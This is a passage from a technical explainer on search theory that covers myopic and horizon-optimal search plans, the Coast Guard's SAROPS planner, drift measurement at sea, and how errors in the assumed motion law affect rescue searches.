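If the planner fixes the guess in advance as cell k, the search fails only if the target escapes detection and ends up somewhere other than k. The planner can therefore ignore every path that ends in k and find the best detection plan for the others. After doing this for each possible k, the planner chooses the guess with the lowest probability of failure.

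The resulting plan can concentrate on the area that a detection plan searches least. For example, the stationary raft from the first section is in the west with probability 0.8. The best ten-hour detection plan searches mostly in the west and finds the raft 70.6% of the time, and guessing after a failed search raises the chance of success to 85.3%. But if a correct guess is as good as a detection, the crew should spend all ten hours in the east and name the west if they find nothing. They are then wrong only if the raft is in the east and they miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × exp(−2), or 2.7%.

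Some searches have to find the target at a particular time or place. For instance, a patrol might need to catch a smuggler's boat inside territorial waters. *Surveillance Search for a Moving Target* treats such cases by ending the search only when a detection meets certain conditions, so the searcher may detect the target several times before the search ends.

### A searcher who has to travel

In all the plans so far, the searcher can put effort anywhere in any period. But a slow searcher, such as a ship or a person on foot, may be able to search only the cell it is in and move to a neighbouring cell in the next period.

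Brown's argument then fails in two ways. The searcher can't blend two plans, because a single searcher can't divide its effort between two routes at once. The planner also can't improve the plan for one period while leaving the others alone, because a new cell at three o'clock may be too far from the cells planned for two and four.

Myopic plans also lose their guarantee. Suppose the searcher starts in the third of five cells in a row, can move one cell before each look, and has two looks that never miss. A stationary target is in the second cell with probability 0.1 and in the fifth with probability 0.9. A myopic searcher goes to the second cell because its first look can't reach the fifth. From there, its second look can't reach the fifth cell either, so its overall chance of success is 10%. Going to the fourth cell and then the fifth finds the target 90% of the time, though the first look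 is certain to fail.

A searcher who can stay put or move in four directions on a square grid has about 30 billion possible routes over 15 periods. The number of routes is only part of the difficulty. The value of a look depends on all the earlier looks, so a computer can't compare two routes to the same cell by a single running total. It can do that when finding the shortest route across a city, without listing every route, because the length of a street doesn't depend on how the driver reached it.

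Trummel and Weisinger proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-hard even for a stationary target, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. A simple case shows why the problem is hard. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of n cells, and the searcher has n looks, each of which detects a target in the cell searched with probability g. The overall chance of detection can reach g only if the searcher visits every cell exactly once, because a repeated look adds less to that chance than a first one. An algorithm that always found the best search could therefore also determine whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

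### Looking for the best route

In 1984, Eagle formulated this search as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden. The searcher keeps track of their own cell, i, and of the belief π, which gives the probability that the target is in each cell. With n looks left, the best achievable probability of detection is

V_n(i, π) = max over cells j within reach of i of [g × π_j + (1 − g × π_j) × V_{n−1}(j, π′)]

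where π′ is the belief after a failed look in j and one period of target movement, and V_0 is zero. The first term is the chance that the next look succeeds, and the second is the chance that it fails and a later one succeeds.

The computer can't calculate V_n separately for every π, because π can take infinitely many values. But for any fixed route, the probability of detection is an average over the target's possible starting cells, weighted by π, so it is linear in π. The computer can then represent V_n by a finite list of routes and drop any route that isn't best for any belief. The list can still grow very quickly.

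Ordinarily, decision processes of this kind require a policy that specifies an action for each possible observation. Here the search continues only after a failed look, so the searcher can fix the entire route in advance. Lejeune, Royset and Ma (2023), in *Multi-Agent Search for a Moving and Camouflaging Target*, trace this point to a 1979 paper by Stewart and note that it assumes there are no false alarms. An auditor could not rely on this simplification, because probes do raise false alarms, and the best place to look next may depend on which ones have occurred.

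Stewart also worked on branch and bound, which avoids examining most routes. The computer builds routes one cell at a time. For each partial route, it calculates an upper bound on the probability of detection that any completion could achieve. If that bound is below the probability for a complete route it has already found, it discards the partial route and all its completions.

Letting the searcher spread the remaining effort freely gives a natural upper bound. Every real route is also a possible plan in this easier problem, so the unrestricted optimum is at least as high as the value of the best route. The forward-backward algorithm can compute this optimum, but each pass gives a value at or below it. A program that stops early therefore has to add the previous section's bound on the remaining gap, or it may discard the best route.

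Eagle and Yee's 1990 method keeps more of the original restriction. The searcher may divide, but the parts must still move between neighbouring cells. This gives a tighter bound but requires solving a harder convex problem at each step.

Another bound uses the expected number of detections, as if the search continued after finding the target. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one detection. Each remaining look adds a fixed amount to it, whatever the other looks are, so a computer can easily compute the best way to complete the search as a longest path through a network of places and times. Lejeune and colleagues describe methods of this kind as effective for a single searcher.

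### Fifty searchers and a target that sometimes disappears

Their own model allows several searchers with different speeds, sensors and endurance. The target also switches at random between a visible mode and a camouflaged mode, in which no sensor can detect it. They believe no earlier work had modelled this. The target's state becomes a pair, its cell and its mode, and the sensitivity is zero in the camouflaged mode. The target doesn't hide in response to a searcher, so the search is still one-sided.

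In their tests, the target starts at the centre of a 9-by-9 grid and the searchers enter from the left. The tests run for 15 periods and use 1,000 sampled target paths. The researchers fix the searchers' total capability so that they have a 94% chance of finding a visible target if they all search its cell in the same period. With 50 searchers, the best plan finds the target 66% of the time if it never camouflages and 54% of the time if it does. The two kinds of target also move by slightly different rules, so camouflage may not explain the whole difference.

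Splitting the same total capability among more searchers makes little difference. Without camouflage, ten searchers find the target with probability 65.8% and fifty with 66.0%. The larger group can spread out more finely, but this helps only slightly.

Limited endurance, however, changes the plan noticeably. In a test with five searchers who could stay out for only 9 or 12 periods, one set out at once, another waited three periods, and the other three entered the grid in the seventh. Waiting lets the target spread towards them and saves them time travelling through empty cells.

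Lejeune and colleagues compute these plans using the fact that the searchers make a whole number of looks. If all looks are equally effective, the exponential in the detection formula can take only a limited set of values along each target path. They replace it with linear expressions that are exact at those values, so they can use standard software for linear problems with whole-number variables. In one comparison, their version solved all 18 cases within 15 minutes each, while three general-purpose nonlinear solvers solved 9, 10 and 14. A case with 50 identical searchers took less than a minute.

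Problems where the target can follow any path of a Markov chain are much harder to solve. With three identical searchers and no camouflage, the direct method took 9 seconds for 10 periods, 278 seconds for 11 and 1,604 seconds for 12. For 15 periods, even the best method tested left a 17% gap after 15 minutes between its best plan's chance of failure and the lowest chance it had not ruled out. Problems were harder still when the searchers' sensors differed. With 18 periods and 15 searchers whose sensors were of two qualities, the gap was 192%.

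Sampling paths from the chain is much faster, but a small sample can make a plan look far better than it is. In the 12-period case, the true minimum probability of missing the target is 0.504. Optimizing over 1,000 sampled paths took two seconds and gave a minimum of 0.501. Using 100 paths gave 0.293, because the plan was fitted to those particular paths, most of which the real target would not follow.

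## How the US Coast Guard plans a search at sea

The US Coast Guard has used computer simulation to plan searches since 1974. Its current software, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS), simulates a target's movement with particles and uses failed searches as evidence about where the target is. It does not compute a plan that is optimal over the whole planning horizon.

### From CASP to SAROPS

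The first system was Computer-Assisted Search Planning (CASP). Richardson, Stone and colleagues recall in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering* that work on it began in the summer of 1970 at Daniel H. Wagner, Associates, the firm where Brown worked. The team tried a few analytic methods, then turned to simulating many possible positions.

CASP stored only a latitude, a longitude and a weight for each particle. The Coast Guard's mainframe had so little memory that the program kept the particles on disk and read them in one at a time. Users could start the particles around a reported position, spread them evenly over an area such as a fishing ground, or place them along the route in a float plan or flight plan. The program then moved them using Navy ocean data, with random errors. After a failed search, it multiplied the weight of every particle in the searched area by the probability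 that the search would miss a target there. Staff worked out that probability from printed tables.

In 1973 a freighter and a tanker collided in the Gulf of Mexico, and 520 containers of cyanide went into the sea. The firm quickly adapted CASP to follow many targets at once and used the positions of the containers already found to estimate where and when the rest would come ashore.

The Navy used a descendant of CASP to hunt submarines. A sonar contact can leave most of the probability on a few particles, so the Navy's program copied the high-probability particles and deleted the low-probability ones. The original CASP lacked this step and had no procedure for updating after a contact, because its searches ended when someone found the target. An audit in which probes raise false alarms would be closer to the Navy's problem, since the search has to continue after an uncertain detection.

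Development of SAROPS began in 2003, and the Coast Guard put it into service in January 2007. Amver's *Updated Coast Guard SAR Addendum* (2009) reports that the Coast Guard adopted it in its manual as the primary search planning tool. The Philippine Coast Guard has since adopted it too, according to GMA Integrated News' *PCG gets advanced SAR planning system for maritime safety, disaster response*.

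The Coast Guard built a web-based version 3.0 of SAROPS because version 2.5 runs on an obsolete mapping program, and opened the new version for training in October 2024, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 434/24* (2024). In May 2025 only version 2.5 was authorized for real searches, but the Coast Guard aimed to make 3.0 fully operational between July and September of that year, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 223/25* (2025). No public notice seems to confirm that this happened. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026) and Shapiro's *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy* (2026) describe a wider rewriting of search policy and training but don't mention SAROPS.

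The Coast Guard presents version 3.0 mainly as a simpler and faster interface. The 2010 paper by Kratzke and colleagues is still the most detailed public account of the mathematics, though later versions of the software may differ from what it describes.

### Simulating the accident

When a boat is overdue, the information about it often conflicts. A relative might name one fishing ground while a faint radio call suggests another. The controller, who runs the search from shore, sorts the information into scenarios, each a consistent story of what may have happened, and gives each scenario a weight.

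SAROPS simulates 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 particles for each scenario. Every scenario gets the same number, so each particle in a less likely scenario carries less weight. With 5,000 particles per scenario and scenario weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each particle starts with a probability of 0.00016 in the first scenario and 0.00004 in the second.

In the simplest scenario, the boat gets into trouble near its last known position. SAROPS draws each particle's starting point from a bell-shaped distribution around that position, and its starting time from a second bell-shaped distribution. If the controller knows only the general area, SAROPS draws starting points evenly from a polygon covering that area.

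A voyage takes more work, because the boat was under way before the accident. The controller marks the regions the boat probably passed through. For each particle, SAROPS draws a point in each region and connects the points into a track. If it drew the points independently, about half the tracks would cross from one side of the route to the other. They would bunch together midway between regions, and the map would show a falsely high probability there. SAROPS therefore correlates the draws, so a particle that starts on the right of the route usually stays there.

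The program also has to decide when the accident happened. By default, every moment of the voyage is equally likely. The controller can add a hazard, which is an area where trouble was more likely during a certain period, with an intensity of 1, 3, 5 or 10. Each hour in a hazard of intensity 5 counts as five ordinary hours. If a ten-hour voyage includes two hours in such a hazard, the probability that the accident happened there is

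(5 × 2) / (8 + 5 × 2) = 0.56

instead of 0.20. The hazard has no effect on whether there was an accident, because every particle in a voyage scenario gets into trouble at some point. It affects only where and when.

Finally, SAROPS gives each particle a type, such as a raft or a person in the water, using probabilities that the controller sets for each scenario. Within a scenario, those probabilities are the same whenever and wherever the accident happened. This assumption could be wrong if, say, the boat sank in a storm too quickly for anyone to launch the raft.

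### Drift

After the accident, current and wind move the particle. The current carries it at the current's velocity. The wind pushes on the part of the object above the surface while the water drags on the part below, so the object moves much more slowly than the wind and often slightly to one side. Sailors call this wind-driven movement leeway. A strong wind can carry a raft a long way but has little effect on a swimmer.

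Two rafts of the same type can drift differently, so SAROPS draws a leeway rate for each particle and keeps it for the whole simulation. The sideways part of the leeway switches between left and right at random times. The rates are based on field measurements, many of them made by Arthur Allen, who was for years the Coast Guard's only oceanographer.

Wind and current data come on a grid. SAROPS averages the values at the three nearest grid points, giving closer points more weight, and interpolates between the times it has data for. It then adds a random error to each particle's speeds at every time step, because the data are never exactly right.

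These errors are correlated over time. The correlation between a particle's error now and its error an hour later is ½, and it halves again with each further hour. Without this correlation, the errors would mostly cancel out. Suppose the error in the eastward current has a standard deviation of 0.2 knots. After 12 hours, this error alone would give the particles' eastward positions a standard deviation of 1.1 nautical miles. That figure would be only 0.3 miles if SAROPS drew a new, independent error every ten minutes, and 2.4 miles if each particle kept the same error throughout.

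### After a failed search

CASP treated every particle in a searched area alike, while SAROPS compares each particle's path with the path of the searching aircraft or ship.

It divides the searcher's route into straight legs and finds the closest distance between the searcher and the particle on each leg, with both of them moving. A curve then gives the probability of detection at that distance. The curve depends on the searcher, the type of target and conditions such as the height of the waves. If d_k is the closest distance on leg k and λ(d_k) is the probability of detection there, then

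probability of missing the particle = product over all legs k of (1 − λ(d_k))

With several searchers, SAROPS multiplies their probabilities of missing the particle too.

This is the first section's detection formula in another form. Each leg adds −ln(1 − λ(d_k)) to the total search effort along the particle's path, and the probability of missing the particle is exp(−total). SAROPS therefore also assumes that looks are independent.

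SAROPS uses these probabilities to update the particles' weights by Bayes' rule. In a small example, a missing fisherman is in a raft with probability 0.6 and in the water with probability 0.4. We use four particles instead of thousands, and the aircraft flies two legs.

| Particle | Weight before | Chance of a miss on leg 1 | Chance of a miss on leg 2 | Weight × both chances | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
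| Raft near the tracks | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Raft further downwind | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.41 |
| Swimmer near the tracks | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 0.22 |
| Swimmer further away | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.34 |

The numbers in the fifth column add up to 0.581, which was the probability that the search would fail. Dividing each number by this total gives the new weights.

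The probability that the fisherman is in a raft has fallen from 60% to 44%, and if he is in one, he is almost certainly downwind. The probability that he is near the tracks has fallen from 50% to 24%, and if he is there, there is an 89% chance that he is in the water. A second search of the same area should therefore fly tracks that are closer together, because an aircrew can see a swimmer only from a short distance.

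### Choosing the rectangles

The Planner, the part of SAROPS that recommends where to search, gives each aircraft or ship a rectangle to cover in equally spaced parallel tracks. It counts only 85% of the time on scene as searching and leaves the rest for manoeuvring and investigating sightings.

An aircraft that flies at 100 knots and has four hours on scene can therefore fly 340 nautical miles of track. The area it can search is this length times the spacing between tracks, so with tracks one mile apart it can cover 340 square miles, such as a rectangle 20 miles by 17. Doubling the spacing doubles the area but makes the aircraft more likely to miss a target inside it. If the aircraft effectively sweeps a strip one mile wide, the exponential formula gives a 63% probability of detection in the smaller area and 39% in the larger one.

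The Planner has to choose each rectangle's position, shape and angle, and the direction in which the searcher follows the pattern. Direction matters because the target drifts during the search. Two aircraft can't have overlapping rectangles, and neither can two ships.

In its first attempt, the Planner places the rectangles one at a time. It starts with the most probable cell, then adds or removes a row or column of cells as long as this raises the probability of success. That probability is the chance that the target is in the rectangle times the chance of detecting it if it is there. The next rectangle starts in the cell that would be most probable if the searches already placed had failed.

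This procedure can stop too early. Suppose four cells in a row contain the target with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.25, and the searcher can sweep an area equal to two cells. Starting from the first cell, the probabilities of success are:

| Rectangle | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| First cell | 0.259 |
| First two cells | 0.348 |
| First three cells | 0.341 |
| All four cells | 0.374 |

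The Planner stops at two cells because adding the third makes the result worse, even though searching all four would be better.

It then tries to improve the arrangement with small changes to one rectangle at a time, choosing from 12 kinds of move. It alternates between removing overlaps and raising the probability of success. When this no longer helps, it picks a rectangle at random, moves it to the cell where the target would most likely be if every planned search failed, and grows it again from there.

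In the example, such a jump takes the rectangle to the fourth cell. Growing it back towards the first raises the probability of success from 0.216 to 0.253, 0.316 and then 0.374, so this time the Planner reaches the best of the four rectangles. A jump is not guaranteed to help in a real search. The Planner keeps trying until its time runs out or the controller stops it, then reports the best arrangement it has found.

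### Testing plans on 1,500 particles

After the first placement, the Planner evaluates each arrangement by comparing the searchers' paths with the particles' paths, as in the update after a failed search. It tests so many arrangements that using every particle would be slow, so it samples 1,500 particles, or more if the estimate would be too uncertain. This typically cuts the number of particles by a factor of ten.

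The Planner uses the same sample of particles for every arrangement. With a new sample each time, a small change to a rectangle might appear to help only because the new particles happened to suit it. But reusing the sample makes the estimate for the selected arrangement too high on average, because the Planner selects the arrangement with the highest estimate, and this favours rectangles that happen to contain too many of the sampled particles. For an arrangement chosen in advance, the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

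For example, suppose two separate rectangles each have a 40% probability of containing the target, and a search always finds a target inside its rectangle. In a random sample of 1,500 particles, one rectangle will usually contain slightly more than 40% of the particles and the other slightly less. The higher of the two estimates averages 40.9%, although the true probability is 40% for both. Comparing more rectangles increases the overestimate. The same effect made plans look far too good when Lejeune and colleagues fitted them to only 100 sampled paths.

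Kratzke and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, because SAROPS evaluates the final arrangement on all the particles before reporting its probability of success. That corrects the estimate, but the Planner may already have rejected a slightly better arrangement because it did worse on the sample.

### How SAROPS relates to Brown's algorithm

The Planner designs the next search to increase the probability of detection as much as possible. If that search fails, SAROPS updates the particles and the Planner designs another. This approach is myopic, meaning that it doesn't consider later searches when planning the next one. In the previous section's sonar example, it would search the east first and miss the best chance to find the target in the south.

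The Planner's solution for the next search is also only a local maximum, meaning that none of the small changes the Planner tries would improve it. Brown's guarantee doesn't apply, because an aircraft can't blend two rectangles as his proof requires. The solution may therefore be much worse than the best one, which is why the Planner needs its random jumps.

The Planner does use Brown's reasoning within a single search. When it makes a jump, it chooses the rectangle's new size and position using the probabilities that would hold if the searches of all the other rectangles failed. Brown's method conditions on failure in other periods instead of failure by other searchers. The Planner also plans for all available searchers together, even if one arrives several hours after another.

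SAROPS handles motion much like Stone's version of the algorithm, which also uses weighted simulated paths. Stone co-wrote the SAROPS paper, but it does not compare the Planner's results with a horizon-optimal plan.

The loss from planning one search at a time may often be small, as it was in most of the Navy's examples. The guarantee of at least half the optimal probability assumed the best possible search in each period. If the Planner achieves at least 90% of the best possible gain in every period, then by the same argument, the guarantee falls to 47%.

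Survival is a stronger reason to plan ahead, as the previous section's example of cold and warm water showed. SAROPS has water temperatures for estimating how long someone could live, but the Planner maximizes the probability of detecting the person, whether or not they are still alive.

### The rescue of John Aldridge

In the early hours of July 23, 2013, John Aldridge fell from the lobster boat *Anna Mary*, 40 miles off Montauk, New York. His two crewmates were asleep, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *A Speck in the Sea*, Aldridge's book about the accident. Aldridge was supposed to wake his partner, Anthony Sosinski, before midnight but had decided to let him sleep, according to WorkBoat's *Man overboard lives to tell the tale*. Several hours had passed by the time Sosinski found him missing, so the searchers did not know when or where he had fallen in.

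The Coast Guard and about 20 volunteer boats joined the search, but for much of it the Coast Guard was looking in the wrong area. That changed when Pete Winters, a civilian search controller, pieced together where Aldridge was likely to be, according to The Suffolk Times' *Southold native’s rescue recounted in Sunday NYT*. A helicopter was already turning for Cape Cod when its pilot spotted him, as one of the crew recalls in HeraldNet's *Lobsterman shares his tale of 12 hours floating on his boots*. The crew had been searching for nine hours, and Aldridge had been in the water for 12.

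Metron, the company that developed the mapping and planning parts of SAROPS, claims in *An Overboard Long Island Lobsterman* that the software "led the Coast Guard to the rescue". Metron is describing its own product, and the newspaper account gives much of the credit to Winters. The software and Winters may both have been necessary, because SAROPS can calculate where someone would drift only after a person supplies a starting place and time.

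Failed searches can raise the weight of a scenario that the controller underrated, but not of one the controller left out. Suppose a controller gives the true scenario a weight of 0.1 and a false one 0.9. The crew searches the false area twice, each time with a 70% chance of finding anyone there. After both searches fail, the true scenario has a probability of 55%, so the next search can go to the right place. If the controller had left the true scenario out, its weight would stay at zero however many searches failed. The only warning would be that two searches with a combined 91% chance of success had found nothing. An auditor would have the same problem after leaving out the part of a model that held the hidden objective.

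### What single rescues can show

People have credited SAROPS with several rescues, including Aldridge's. Soon after the software entered service, it helped searchers find a man who had fallen from a cruise ship and spent eight hours in the water, according to Marine Link's *SAROPS Software Supports Coast Guard Rescue* (2007). The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 351/25* (2025) honours a team that used SAROPS during Hurricane Milton to find Joseph Tessa alive in a fishing cooler 20 hours after his boat capsized. The team had also received alerts from a distress beacon.

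These cases show that controllers can use SAROPS under pressure, and that searches planned with it sometimes succeed. They don't show whether another method would have found the same people, or how often SAROPS sends searchers to the wrong place. Successful rescues are also more likely than failed searches to make the news or win awards.

The outcome of a single search is weak evidence of how good the plan was, because a plan with a 60% chance of success still fails four times in ten, and a worse plan can succeed by luck. To distinguish reliably between methods that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, researchers would need nearly 400 comparable searches with each.

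No published study seems to compare rescue rates with and without SAROPS, or to check how well its maps predict where people are found. *Evaluating Search Effectiveness*, a presentation by the U.S. Coast Guard's search and rescue office, compares optimized and less efficient plans for a simulated person in the water. Such a comparison can show how much the Planner helps if the simulated drift and detection are realistic, but it doesn't test whether they are. The presentation also notes that good planning needs a lot of data, because each sensor's performance varies with distance, type of target and conditions.

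Researchers could test the maps using past rescues. If the maps are accurate, about half the targets should turn up inside the areas that SAROPS gave a 50% chance of containing them. But past rescues would make the maps look more accurate than they are, because searchers are less likely to find people who drift into areas the maps mark as improbable. Releasing objects with satellite trackers avoids this bias, since researchers can follow them wherever they drift.

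## Where the motion law comes from, and what an error in it costs

Brown's guarantee holds only if the planner's motion law is right. At sea, researchers estimate that law from field trials, and forecasters supply the wind and current for the day of the search. Both make errors, some of which are harmless and some of which can ruin a plan.

### Measuring how things drift

Researchers measure an object's leeway, the motion through the water that wind causes, by putting the object in the sea and tracking it. *Wind-induced drift of objects at sea* (Breivik, Allen and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2008 trial off Norway with an oil drum, a scale model of a shipping container, and a Second World War mine filled with sand instead of explosives.

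Each object had a current meter, which recorded its movement relative to the water. The container also carried a wind gauge for all three, since the others were too small to carry one. The researchers averaged the readings over ten-minute periods, split the leeway into downwind and crosswind parts, and fitted a straight line to each. For the downwind part, the line is

downwind leeway = slope × wind speed + offset + error

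The slope is the leeway coefficient, and the spread is the standard deviation of the error. The container had a slope of 1.8%, an offset of 1.4 cm per second and a spread of 3.0 cm per second. The drum's values were 0.75%, 2.7 cm per second and 2.8 cm per second.

In a wind of 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, the container would therefore travel 4.5 nautical miles downwind through the water in 12 hours, and the drum would travel 2.4. If a container stayed one standard deviation off the line for all 12 hours, it would end up 0.7 nautical miles from its predicted position.

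The drift of people is harder to predict. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026), which plans drone searches for people who have fallen overboard, uses a downwind slope of 1.93% and a spread of 8.3 cm per second, which amounts to 1.9 miles over the same 12 hours. Some object classes are also very broad. Breivik and colleagues mention a general one for people in the water that combines the dead with people in survival suits and life jackets.

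The trials cover a limited range of conditions. The container's 95 readings span about 16 hours of drifting in winds of up to 11 metres per second, so a planner who uses its coefficient in a gale is extrapolating. Many older coefficients come from trials where researchers tracked the object and subtracted a current measured nearby. Results from these trials have a much larger spread than results from trials with a current meter on the object.

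Crosswind drift can also matter. A sailing boat may drift so far to the left or right of the wind that its possible positions form two separate areas, one on each side. Objects occasionally switch sides, or jibe. Breivik and colleagues cite an average rate of 4% per hour for small objects. At that rate, 39% would switch at least once in 12 hours. SAROPS simulates these switches, but the Norwegian model described in *An Operational Search and Rescue Model for the Norwegian Sea* (Breivik and Allen, 2008) keeps every particle on the side where it starts. The drone paper gives a jibing frequency of 50% with no unit of time, possibly through confusion with the even chance of starting on either side.

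### Forecasts and buoys

Even with a perfect leeway coefficient, predicting drift requires a wind forecast. Breivik and Allen compared 12-hour forecasts with observations at a weather station in the Norwegian Sea and found a typical error of 2.6 metres per second in both the east-west and north-south directions. An error of that size changes the container's predicted leeway by 4.7 cm per second, more than the spread in the trial.

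However, Breivik and Allen found that random errors in wind and current changed how far their particles spread by less than 2%, and concluded that uncertainty about leeway matters far more. This is largely because their model, unlike SAROPS, draws new, independent wind and current errors at every time step, while each particle keeps the same leeway error throughout.

Real forecast errors can last for hours. In *Evaluating the leeway coefficient for different ocean drifters using operational models* (2020), Sutherland, Soontiens and colleagues released six types of floating instrument and tracked them for 12 days. They then used winds and currents from a Canadian and a Norwegian forecasting system to calculate, at each recorded position, the leeway coefficient that would have reproduced the instrument's actual movement.

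For the two types that floated at the surface, the coefficient was typically about 3%, in line with direct measurements, but its standard deviation was 2 to 3 percentage points. In a wind of 10 metres per second, that spread amounts to an error of 20 to 30 cm per second, compared with about 3 cm per second in the container trial. The comparison is rough, because the objects differ and dividing by the wind speed exaggerates errors in light winds.

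Sutherland and colleagues trace the largest part of the variation to badly forecast inertial currents, which flow in circles because of the Earth's rotation. At a latitude of 60 degrees, one circle takes about 14 hours. The effect of a forecast error in such a current largely cancels out over a full circle, but the predicted position is furthest off after about seven hours, when a search may well be under way.

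They also show that a coefficient depends on the drift model it is used in. Waves carry floating objects roughly downwind, and most published coefficients already include this effect. When Sutherland and colleagues modelled the waves separately, the coefficient fell by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. A planner who added wave drift to an ordinary coefficient would count the effect of the waves twice. In the same wind, this would move the prediction nearly three miles too far in 12 hours.

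Rescuers can check the current by dropping a buoy near the target's last known position. The buoy transmits its position as it drifts, which shows the actual current, but only along the buoy's path and only after it enters the water. Good data are harder to get near the shore, where most rescues happen. Breivik and Allen note that the vast majority take place within 40 km of the shore, and Arthur Allen told Soundings in 2009 that wind and current data were fairly easy to get for the open sea but hard to find for bays, estuaries and harbours.

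Few tests check the whole prediction. In a 2003 exercise, rescue services released a life raft, tracked it for 24 hours and recovered it near the centre of the roughly 90-square-mile area the Norwegian model had predicted. The model did equally well in a second exercise in 2004, when its search area grew 25% to 50% as fast as those from older methods. Breivik and Allen stress that these cases are not an evaluation. A smaller area saves search effort only if it still contains the target as often as the model predicts, and two exercises are too few to show whether it does.

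### Three kinds of ignorance

A planner can be uncertain about the target's movement in three ways. In the simplest, the target moves randomly under a known law. The planner doesn't know which way the next gust will push the raft but does know the probabilities, and the forward-backward algorithm fully accounts for them.

The planner may also be unsure which of several motion laws is correct. For example, a raft's leeway coefficient stays roughly constant during a search, but the planner doesn't know its value. The planner can give each particle its own fixed coefficient, which treats each value as a separate law. Failed searches can then shift the weights of these laws, as they do in a mixture of scenarios.

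Finally, the planner's set may not include the true motion law. The Norwegian model left out capsizing and swamping, which drastically change an object's leeway, because researchers had too little data. Failed searches can't correct this, just as they can't correct for a scenario that the controller leaves out. Updating on them only shifts probability towards the upright rafts that best fit the evidence.

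### A plan for the wrong law

The example with cells A and B shows how much harm a wrong motion law can do. The planner believes that after the first period a target in A will move out of reach, while a target in B will stay. Suppose a target in A actually stays and a target in B moves out of reach.

Both the horizon-optimal and the myopic plan spend the whole second unit of effort on B, where there is no longer anything to find. They can succeed only in the first period:

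horizon-optimal: 0.4 × (1 − exp(−0.797)) + 0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.203)) = 0.220 + 0.110 = 0.330

myopic: 0.4 × (1 − exp(−0.297)) + 0.6 × (1 − exp(−0.703)) = 0.103 + 0.303 = 0.406

The planner expected the horizon-optimal plan to find the target with probability 0.640, so the wrong law cut the plan's chance of success almost in half. With the right law, the planner would have used the first unit on B and the second on A, which finds the target with probability 1 − exp(−1) = 0.632.

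The myopic plan does better because its first search depends only on where the target is now. The horizon-optimal plan relies more heavily on the motion law in this case, because it moves half a unit from B to A in the first period on the assumption that B can be searched later.

But some errors in the law are harmless. If a target stays put whichever cell it is in, the planner is still wrong about A, but the horizon-optimal plan finds the target with probability 0.640, the best any plan could do. This is because the plan relies on a target in B staying there for the second period, and it does.

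A simulation can't measure how much an error in the motion law harms a search if the simulated target follows the same law the planner assumes. *A^SAR* (2025) presents an algorithm for planning rescue searches and tests it on scenarios from a drift model that uses the Coast Guard's coefficients. Particles from the same model also set the probabilities the planner assigns to the target's location. This is a fair way to compare planning methods, but it doesn't test whether the coefficients are accurate.

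### Believed and true probabilities

In two recent papers, Liang Hong, a mathematician at the University of Texas at Dallas, distinguishes a searcher's believed probability of detection from the true one. The believed probability averages over all the places the target might be, while the true probability depends only on the effort spent where the target actually is. For the stationary raft in the first section, the planner believes the best ten-hour search has a 70.6% chance of success. The true probability is 81.6% if the raft is in the west and 26.4% if it is in the east.

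Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proves that, under mild conditions, a different probability map would have led to a search with a higher true probability of detection. One such map gives more probability to the target's actual location. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, adds that no method can find the plan with the highest true probability of detection, because that plan puts all the effort at the target's location, which the searcher doesn't know.

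These results are a weak criticism of optimal search, as Hong acknowledges, because nobody can plan a search with a map that requires hindsight. They also concern only stationary targets. Hong expects the 2025 results to extend to moving targets but doesn't prove it.

His result about long searches is more useful to a planner. If the map gives the target's actual location some probability, the true probability of detection under the optimal plan approaches one as the total effort grows. If the map leaves that location out, the true probability stays at zero. Hong mentions the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where the initial model was wrong in this way. With a moving target, even a correct starting map may not be enough. In the A and B example, no amount of effort on B in the second period would find a target that had already left.

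Hong also considers what to do when two sources disagree about where the target is. The planner can average the sources' probability maps and make one plan, or make a plan for each map and average the plans. In one of his examples, a source with weight ¾ gives the target's actual cell a probability of 0.99, and a source with weight ¼ gives it 0.17. Averaging the plans puts more effort in that cell. With a sensitivity of 1 and six units of effort, the searcher finds the target with probability 98.9% by averaging the plans, compared with 97.4% by averaging the maps.

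This advantage disappears if the more confident source is wrong. If the target is in the other cell, averaging the plans finds it with probability 77.1%, and averaging the maps finds it with probability 90.5%. Averaging the maps, which is what scenario weights do, is therefore safer here.

### Guarding against several laws

Sometime after 1963, search planners working by hand began to allow for uncertain drift with the Min/Max technique. They calculated the target's position at the lowest and highest plausible leeway rates, then planned a search around both positions. Frost and Stone call it the most notorious of several changes that were inconsistent with the theory behind the Coast Guard's method. A planner who has only the two extremes doesn't know how likely each drift rate is, and so has a poor basis for dividing the search effort.

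A planner who can list the possible laws but doesn't trust any particular weights can instead choose the plan with the best worst-case result. Because the probability of detection is concave in the plan, this plan is also horizon-optimal for the weights that make the search hardest. The planner can look for it by running the forward-backward algorithm, raising the weight of whichever law gives the worst result, and repeating.

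In the A and B example, the hardest weights on the two opposite laws are equal. The resulting plan puts 0.297 on A and 0.703 on B in the first period, as the myopic plan does, then splits the second unit evenly. It finds the target with probability 0.523 under either law. No plan can guarantee more, because no plan has a higher average detection probability when the two laws are weighted equally.

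The table compares this worst-case plan with the other two, which both assume that only a target in B stays. The last column gives the result of the best plan for the true law.

| What the target really does after period 1 | Horizon-optimal | Myopic | Worst-case | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves A, stays in B | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.523 | 0.640 |
| Stays in A, leaves B | 0.330 | 0.406 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
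| Stays in either cell | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Moves from either cell to a third cell, C | 0.330 | 0.406 | 0.406 | 0.781 |

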